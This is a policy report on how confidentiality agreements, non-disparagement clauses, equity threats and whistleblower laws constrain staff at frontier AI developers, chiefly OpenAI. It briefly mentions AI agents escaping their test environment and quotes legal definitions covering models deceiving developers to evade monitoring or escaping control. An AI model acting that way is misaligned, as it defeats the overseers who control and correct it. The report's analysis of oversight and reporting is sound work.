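### What each kind of contract forbids

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids sharing information that isn't public, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising a company, even with facts that are public.

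Suppose an engineer thinks a company launched a model too early. An engineer bound only by a confidentiality agreement may say so and cite press reports, but may not reveal the internal test results that support this view. With only a non-disparagement clause, the engineer could publish test results that make the company look good, but may not criticize the launch, even by repeating press reports. An engineer bound by both may not criticize the launch or reveal internal test results.

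Employees usually agree to keep company information confidential when they join and not to disparage the company when they leave, often in return for severance pay. Shen (2024), a lawyer who wants companies to give up non-disparagement clauses, says in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that the clauses have been standard in separation agreements for years.

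### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both restrictions in one agreement. It barred them from ever criticising the company and even from admitting that the agreement existed, according to the original Vox report, quoted by Futurism.

In return for their silence, departing OpenAI employees could keep their vested equity, meaning shares, or rights to share in profits, that they had already earned. Companies normally offer new money for a departing employee's silence, so an employee who refuses is no worse off. At OpenAI, employees who refused risked losing equity they already owned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

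OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. Its termination letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their equity, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and understand a long contract when millions of dollars may depend on it.

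Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and said instead that he wouldn't be able to sell them. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff can't sell shares on a stock exchange and depend on tender offers, occasional sales in which the company lets approved investors buy them. Anyone who didn't sign would be excluded from all future tender offers. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's shares, while making them nearly useless to anyone who refused to sign.

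The founding documents of the holding company that managed employees' equity also let OpenAI choose who took part in tender offers and reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that OpenAI could also buy out former employees at "fair market value". That alarmed some of them because they had had to declare their equity's fair market value to the US tax authority as $0 when they first received it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell for nothing.

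### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, a researcher who later helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He wrote afterwards that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. One press report estimated its value at about $2 million. If both figures are roughly right, losing it would have left the family with at most about $350,000.

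He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, but he didn't yet know what he wanted to say and wasn't sure that this freedom was worth the sacrifice. Even after he refused, the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still prevented him from revealing everything he knew.

Most people, including those who care about safety, would find this bargain hard to refuse. His family would bear the whole loss, while any benefit from his criticism would go mostly to strangers, and he might never have anything important to say. Refusing was also harder because people who had signed couldn't mention the agreement, so someone deciding whether to sign couldn't easily find out whether others had objected. The public, meanwhile, couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet.

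Kokotajlo kept his equity because OpenAI abandoned the threat once it became public, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused to sign. The fact that OpenAI never took anyone's shares is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because the company had no need to carry it out against people who signed.

### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, a day after the first Vox report. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

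Vox then published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day threat, and Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed such exit papers as late as 29 April 2024, about two weeks after Kwon's team had apparently noticed the problem.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, in a court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025). The declaration supported a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's signature proves that he formally approved the documents, but not that he read them closely, since chief executives sign many long documents. Regardless of who knew about the threat, OpenAI used it for about five years and withdrew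 it only after a journalist found out.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce their non-disparagement clauses, CNBC reported. The exception was mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), "a majority" of past employees were released. Senior people have the most power to negotiate a mutual agreement, so the exception may cover some of the best-informed former employees.

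OpenAI changed its rules on share sales in June, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising OpenAI after leaving | Banned for life | Allowed, unless the agreement was mutual |
| Vested equity of people who don't sign | OpenAI could cancel it | OpenAI promises not to |
| Most that one person could sell | In at least two sales, $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff | The same limit for both |
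| Former staff who work for competitors | Excluded from official tender offers | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced sale at "fair market value" | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI promises not to enforce it |
| Sales with too few buyers | Not stated | Current staff sell first |

OpenAI had defended some of the earlier terms. It said the law required it to give all sellers in a tender offer the same information, which could include its finances and unannounced deals with Microsoft, and that it didn't want competitors' employees to see this. The concern was real, but OpenAI evidently found the risk manageable, since it dropped the rule less than two weeks after CNBC reported it.

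### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI's concessions in May and June concerned criticism and money. Anonymous whistleblowers objected that the company's contracts could also keep staff from talking to the government. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law, and described it in a letter to the commission in July 2024, according to The Washington Post (2024).

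They alleged that OpenAI's agreements discouraged employees from reporting violations of securities law, made them give up the SEC's financial rewards for whistleblowers, and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators. Nicodemus (2024) explained that any of these terms could break federal whistleblower rules. The last term would be especially useful to a company that wanted to retaliate, because the company would know which employees had contacted regulators.

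OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. Such a policy helps only if employees know that it overrides a contract that appears to forbid those disclosures. Senator Charles Grassley said that OpenAI's practices seemed to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. He also asked the company for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation it had faced since 2023. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any result of the complaint, so the allegations about regulators remain unproven. OpenAI's own documents do confirm the threats to equity.

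### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in the summer of 2024 that his company, too, had included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June, two weeks after the OpenAI story broke.

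McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. A person who refused Anthropic's terms might lose severance pay, but refusing OpenAI's could mean losing most of what they had earned over several years.

The two companies were more alike in their secrecy. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed an agreement with Anthropic was free to say so, and that some past agreements had been "unclear on this point". A critic who had seen at least one of them replied that it had plainly forbidden the employee to mention the clause. McCandlish then clarified that everyone could now disclose having signed, even if an earlier agreement had forbidden it. Anthropic would still honour some agreements, including mutual ones. It corrected the practice without a lawsuit or a leak of its own documents, but only after a competitor's contracts had caused a scandal.

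### Pressures that remain without these clauses

Employees of a frontier developer have good reasons to stay quiet even if no contract forbids criticism. Many own shares in the company. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in early 2024 to $157 billion that December, when around 400 current and former staff could sell shares to the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Clark (2025) described a planned sale of staff shares at a $500 billion valuation. A $2 million stake held from the first of these valuations to the last would have grown to $12.5 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

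Suppose an employee has $10 million in unsold shares and reveals something that lowers the company's value by 5%. The employee loses $500,000 even if the company doesn't punish them. If 600 colleagues hold the same amount, they lose $300 million between them, and some of them will probably be angry. They may also sincerely believe the disclosure was unfair.

Share sales can make it easier to speak out, because an employee who has already turned shares into cash can better afford to be dismissed. More than 600 OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, about $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Employees had to wait two years before they could sell, so newer staff remained more dependent on the company. A stock market listing would also weaken a company's control over who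 sells. Google's staff can already sell their vested shares on the stock market, so Google can't stop a critic from selling the way OpenAI could.

Specialists in frontier AI also have few employers to choose from. These companies all have secrets and may hesitate to hire someone known for disclosing a previous employer's secrets. Markov's case shows that a critic of one company can work for another, though criticising a new employer's rival is much safer than criticising the new employer. Nonprofits and governments also hire people with this expertise, but they can't match a frontier developer's pay.

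Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. A specialist who works in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer willing to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave. Employees can worry about this even if no manager mentions it. There is little evidence of how often it keeps AI researchers from raising concerns.

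Finally, employees may not know enough to be sure that something is wrong. Companies divide sensitive information among teams, partly for security. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, two teams at OpenAI each saw only part of the problem, and someone on either team could have thought it was minor. This division also makes anonymous disclosure riskier. If only five people know a fact, an investigator has only five people to question. This may be another reason insiders' public warnings often contain few details.

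### Claims that OpenAI discouraged research

An employee who doesn't want to leak secrets or resign can sometimes inform the public through research. Several former OpenAI employees have said that this became harder there. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He also said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of such AI. The departures are consistent with his account, but people leave for many reasons, and he had already left the company himself.

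Miles Brundage, who later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave a milder account when he left OpenAI that October. He had led its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AI that could match people at most work. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every subject he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write the company's publication rules, but the restrictions had become too tight for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do independent research. It also disbanded his team and moved its members to other teams (Fortune, 2024).

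Brundage's account is credible partly because he conceded so much to the company. It shows that OpenAI's review process discouraged an experienced researcher from publishing, but not that the company hid a particular danger.

In 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous people who said the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. At least two members of the economic research team left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

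Kwon responded in an internal memo, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*, arguing that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects but that, as a leading AI company, it should build solutions as well as point out problems. That is a sensible ambition for a company but a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because people who may lose their jobs to AI would want to know about that risk whether or not OpenAI had a solution ready.

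The usual security reasons for secrecy hardly apply to economic research, since a forecast of job losses doesn't help anyone steal a model or build a weapon. If OpenAI did hold back such research, it was more likely worried about its reputation or future regulation. The public evidence for this is still mostly what unnamed staff told one publication. A finished study that OpenAI had refused to release, along with its reasons for refusing, would be much stronger evidence.

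### The case for confidentiality

Frontier developers have unusually good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Publishing even a safety test in full can be dangerous if it consists of questions about making a biological weapon and a model's correct answers.

Developers also want to protect ordinary trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI cited them when they sought control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). A company that spends a large sum discovering a better training method has a legitimate interest in keeping it from competitors.

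Colleagues need to trust one another, too. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, it said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If engineers expect every internal message to reach the press, they may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may share information with fewer people, which could leave fewer insiders able to recognise a danger. But employees also need to trust that they can raise a concern without losing their job, and the three researchers said the way OpenAI handled their dismissal discouraged others from speaking openly.

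None of these reasons justifies a ban on criticism. A former employee who uses only public facts to call a company careless doesn't help a thief or a competitor. Non-disparagement clauses protect a company's reputation, sometimes against unfair attacks that it can't easily answer without revealing private facts about the critic. Defamation law already covers false and damaging statements of fact.

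Now that non-disparagement clauses are less common, the harder dispute is over how much confidentiality agreements should cover. In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers wanted their agreements to leave them freer to discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among the company's London staff and called the restrictions a "censorship regime". Whether that description is fair depends on what the agreements prevent the researchers from saying. A general ban on disclosing "confidential information" can cover almost anything a company hasn't announced.

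### What a narrow agreement would protect

A narrower agreement could list the information that would cause harm if it got out, and leave employees free to describe risks and the company's conduct as long as they don't reveal that information. It might separate the two as follows.

| Subject | What stays secret | What an employee could say |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Access keys and the details of an unfixed weakness | That the company left a serious weakness open for months |
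| Tests for dangerous abilities | The hazardous questions and answers | That a model failed, or that the company cut the testing short |
| Safeguards | A working method of getting around them | That managers knew of such a method and launched anyway |
| Research and business | Training methods, customer data and unannounced deals | That the company broke a published safety promise |
| The contract itself | Private details about other people | That the contract exists, and what it forbids |

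Employees can report poor security without giving a thief much help. Saunders, for example, told the Senate that OpenAI's access controls had been poor, but he didn't explain how to get around them.

The penalty for breaking such an agreement matters as much as its wording. A company can ask a court to stop a harmful disclosure or award compensation for it. If the company can instead cancel an employee's shares without going to court, the employee has to consider how the company might interpret the agreement, and will probably avoid saying some things the agreement allows.

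Some information is both a valuable secret and a reason for alarm. The most difficult example is a model that can do much of a company's AI research by itself. The public has a strong interest in knowing about it, but an announcement could make competitors hurry and might reveal how the company built it. A narrow confidentiality agreement could keep that information from the press for a limited time while letting an employee take it immediately to a regulator with a duty to protect it.

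## Reporting channels and the law that protects those who use them

An employee whose contract allows them to report a danger still has to decide whom to tell. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. US law protects whistleblowers from retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, mostly when they go to their managers or the government. If they tell an outside evaluator or a newspaper instead, their employer can usually dismiss them for it.

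### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee's manager can usually act on a concern fastest. If someone ran a safety test badly, the manager can order a new one the same day, and nobody has to make a formal accusation. But the manager may have approved the launch, or may not know what other teams have seen, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A spoken warning also leaves no record, so the employee may struggle to prove later that they were dismissed for giving it.

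An anonymous reporting line usually leads to the company's lawyers or compliance staff, who can investigate without knowing who complained. But they also work for the company, and may have to investigate the executives who set their budget. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets minimum rules for these lines at large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue). These developers must let safety staff report anonymously, and must tell the person who reported every month how the investigation is going and what the company has done about the problem.

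The board can overrule the chief executive, hire its own investigators and stop a launch. SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. That may be too slow, because a report that arrives the day after one briefing could wait almost three months for the next, and a company can release a model in that time. Directors also get most of their information from the managers they oversee.

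A regulator can demand documents and seek fines, and a congressional committee can question executives in public. California's attorney general, who receives reports under SB 53, can sue a large developer that breaks the law and can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public won't see employees' reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This secrecy protects the employee, but it also means an official who ignores a warning may never have to explain why. Employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. It refers each call to the appropriate authority, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, but there may be no such authority for a danger that breaks no rule.

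An outside evaluator such as METR may understand a test result better than most officials, but it can't make the company hand over anything else. An evaluator that already works with the company may also have agreed to limits on talking to its staff, as Apollo Research did at OpenAI. Employees who only want a second opinion can use Third Opinion to ask independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs the service (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026).

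A journalist can reach the public and officials at the same time, including officials who ignored an earlier report. OpenAI dropped its threats to employees' equity within days of the first press report about them. But a journalist may misunderstand the evidence or publish details that help an attacker, and can't guarantee that the company won't identify the source.

### How reviewers rate the companies' own policies

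The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, scores companies' whistleblowing policies. The table gives its overall scores from July and November 2025, and two components of the November scores. The scale appears to run from 0 to 10.

| Company | Overall, July | Overall, November | Range of people the policy covers | How easily those people can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
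| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives its three highest totals, which are almost equal, to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's policy is easy to find but leaves out many of the people the reviewers think it should cover, such as suppliers and job applicants. Anthropic's and Google's policies cover nearly everyone but are hard to find, which limits their benefit to contractors. All three score well below the 8.35 that the institute gave in July to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems.

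Google's and Anthropic's scores rose steeply in four months. The companies may have improved their policies, or the reviewers may have seen more of those policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collected the companies' own answers. OpenAI pointed to a published policy, while Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private.

A whistleblowing policy reveals little about what happens to people who use it. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, no major AI company had published data on outcomes, although companies in other industries routinely do. The most useful figures would be the number of reports each year, the share that led to a change, and the number of people who no longer worked there a year after reporting a concern. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell a company with few problems from one whose staff don't trust its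 reporting channel.

### SB 53's protection for safety staff

California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who tests models for such behaviour clearly qualifies, but a billing engineer who happens to see a failed test probably doesn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

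The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things. One is that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers. The other is that a catastrophic risk makes its work "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

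- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The employee may take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Telling a coworker who lacks that authority doesn't count. The California Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public but isn't on this list, so a safety researcher who used its form would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law for protection.

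A company can't enforce a contract that prevents these reports, or punish an employee for making one. An employee who sues over punishment must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A company that dismissed a researcher two weeks after a report and blamed a reorganisation would need good evidence, such as plans drawn up before the report. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make other staff afraid to report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

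Legislators narrowed who qualifies for protection late in the process, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Safety staff did gain real protection, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their case, but most of a developer's employees gained much less.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code still protects those other employees, because it covers workers in every industry. It protects reports to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law, according to the text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). An employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay damages, a $10,000 penalty, and the employee's lost wages and legal fees, according to the law firm guide Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities*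 (2022). California also presumes that a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, according to the text in LegalFina's *Section § 1101*. This exception matters a great deal at an AI company because a developer could argue that almost any unpublished test result is a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from trade-secret lawsuits if they give a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs.

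### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a legislature, regulator or prosecutor. They have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

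*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as an exception among the states, and Illinois is another. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. They can report to a supervisor or to the government. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay with interest.

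These general laws will also protect employees who report breaches of the two states' new AI laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, once those take effect at the start of 2027. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so many of their safety staff can't rely on New York's or Illinois's broader rules.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, goes furthest in protecting people who report wrongdoing. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the purpose of that law. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the EU's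 AI Office has set up a channel specifically for AI.

The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing. If an employer then dismisses them, the court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Member states must provide full compensation, and temporary relief during the case. The directive works through national laws, so it helps an employee in Paris or Dublin much more than one in San Francisco or at Google DeepMind in London, which is also outside the EU.

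### Dangers that break no law

The "Right to Warn" signatories complained in 2024 that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and legislators have closed only part of that gap. A frontier developer can still create a serious danger without breaking the law, because few laws specify how safe a model has to be.

Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who warned a government body, before the Hugging Face attack, that the company's agents could escape their test environment. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed to be on the safety staff and to reasonably foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The attack killed nobody. The employee could have argued that escaped agents might do far worse next time, but might have hesitated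 to risk a career on that argument.

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. A scientist who tests AI models for the Commerce Department therefore has a protection that a scientist doing the same work at OpenAI lacks.

SB 53 narrows the gap indirectly by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run before launch, a safety researcher could report that without having to show that 50 people might die. An engineer outside the safety team could report it under section 1102.5. This only works if the framework makes specific commitments. Employees have much less to report if the company promised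 "appropriate" testing without naming the tests.

A reasonable argument for protecting only reports of illegal acts is that whether a model is too dangerous is often a matter of judgement, and a company can't keep secrets if every employee who loses a dispute about risk may disclose them. But the usual test already requires the danger to be substantial and specific and the employee's belief to be reasonable. A frustrated employee who can't safely report to a regulator may also go to a newspaper, where the company's secrets would be less safe.

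### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, S.1792, would extend protection against dangers to the private AI industry. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of three things:

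- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Employees could report to the federal attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act. The remedies would include reinstatement, compensation and double back pay. As in California, the employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. Employers couldn't use a confidentiality agreement or a compulsory arbitration clause to take these rights away.

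Gitau and colleagues, who work for organisations that support the bill, criticise the phrase about a company's failure to respond. Suppose a researcher warns officials that a model can help make a biological weapon, and the company adds a weak filter. If the company then dismisses the researcher, it can argue in court that it did respond and that the researcher was therefore never protected. The judge would have to decide whether the filter was good enough before considering the dismissal. No similar federal law has this requirement, and Congress could remove it without changing the rest of the bill.

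They also find that the bill doesn't mention shares. Self-reported figures put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court doubled only the cash half, an engineer who had been out of work for a year would receive about $557,000. That would only replace the lost pay, and would fall short of it if the shares had risen in value. The bill doesn't protect foreign workers' immigration status either, so a dismissed employee might have to leave the country before winning the case.

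Senator Chuck Grassley has presented the bill as a modest measure, and his office quotes him as saying that it isn't about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality". In 2025 the National Whistleblower Center and 21 other groups asked the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill has not become law, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which tracks the bill, lists it as still in committee, with no hearings or other activity. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft House bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

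### One test result, three recipients

Suppose a safety researcher in California finds that an unreleased model gives novices expert-level help with making a deadly virus, and that its safeguards usually fail. Managers plan to release it next week anyway. The researcher could send the unpublished test result to the state attorney general, to an evaluator such as METR, or to a newspaper. The table shows whether each law would protect the researcher from dismissal. The New York and EU entries are for a researcher who works there and writes to the authorities there.

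| Law | Attorney general or other authority | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| California's section 1102.5 | Only if the researcher reasonably believes the company broke a law, and the company may claim a trade secret | No | No |
| New York's section 740 | Yes, usually after trying to tell the employer | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, for a breach of EU law | Generally no | Yes, if an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent |
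| S.1792, if Congress passed it | Doubtful for a state official, yes for a federal one | No | No |

The researcher would be best protected by reporting to the attorney general under SB 53. The researcher works on safety, the law specifically mentions expert-level help with biological weapons, and such a virus could easily kill more than 50 people. The protection would hold even if the test later turned out to be flawed, as long as the researcher's belief was reasonable. If a colleague in sales reported the same result, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, and the colleague would have to identify a law the company had broken, for example by telling the public that the safeguards worked.

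METR might be the best judge of whether the test was sound, but it isn't a public authority. A researcher who wants an expert opinion would be safer going to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models. Because the center is part of the Commerce Department, the researcher could argue that it is a "federal authority" under SB 53.

Evaluators' staff who find something to report face a similar problem. S.1792 covers a developer's employees and contractors, but METR's staff work for METR, whose agreements with developers are often unpaid. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone a company has given access under a written agreement. Congress and the courts have extended whistleblower protections in similar ways before. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a law protecting whistleblowers at public companies also protected the employees of those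 companies' contractors.

Sending the result to all three at once would be riskier than the table suggests. If the company dismissed the researcher, it would cite the leak of confidential information to the newspaper. The leak would be strong evidence that the company would have dismissed the researcher even without the protected report to the attorney general, so that report might help little in court. A cautious researcher would go to the attorney general first and keep a record of the date. But the release is a week away, and SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the attorney general to act, nor does it let an employee go public if nothing happens.

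### What happened to 30 well-known whistleblowers

Legal protection matters less if people with something to report don't trust it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encouraged and discouraged earlier whistleblowers. Beri and Baker chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that helps whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts about each case. Where they couldn't establish a fact in every case, they gave a range.

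At least 26 of the 30 seemed to act partly for moral reasons, but many also had other motives. At least ten held a grudge, and eight hoped for some financial gain, although only four used a legal process that could have paid them. People usually describe their own motives generously. Beri and Baker reduced this bias by comparing different accounts of each case and considering why colleagues had stayed silent, but they couldn't remove it.

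Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unfairly dismissed between 20% and 30%, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17%. Before reporting, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said, and about as many feared retaliation.

Exactly half of the people on the lists first reported the problem inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it. This suggests that many employees give their company a chance to fix a problem before they tell anyone else. But these cases can't show how often internal reporting works, because an employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem is unlikely to become famous. The lists therefore contain mostly people whose employers didn't listen.

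Whistleblowers chosen at random from lists of famous people aren't typical. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and note that their cases leave out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who never reported. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably also much more common in reality than in the sample, which includes only four, two of whom (Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner) lost their anonymity. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, a count of 17 people out of 30 would be consistent with a true retaliation rate from about 39% to 73%. None of the cases involved a frontier AI developer, and a fifth of them came from intelligence work, where secrecy laws are far harsher. The 57–67% range is therefore not a reliable estimate of an individual AI researcher's risk.

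Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine.
2. Set fines high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers.
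7. Hire enough staff to deal with the reports.
8. Publicise the office, including through compulsory training at companies.
9. Build trust, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider a service that advises people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The cases most directly support the ban on retaliation and the advice about trust, since retaliation was common and many whistleblowers had doubted that reporting would achieve anything. The recommendation to pay whistleblowers relies mainly on other research. The advice service suits AI particularly well because an engineer may not know whether a worrying test result amounts to "reasonable cause" under SB 53, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal the concern.

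### Paying whistleblowers

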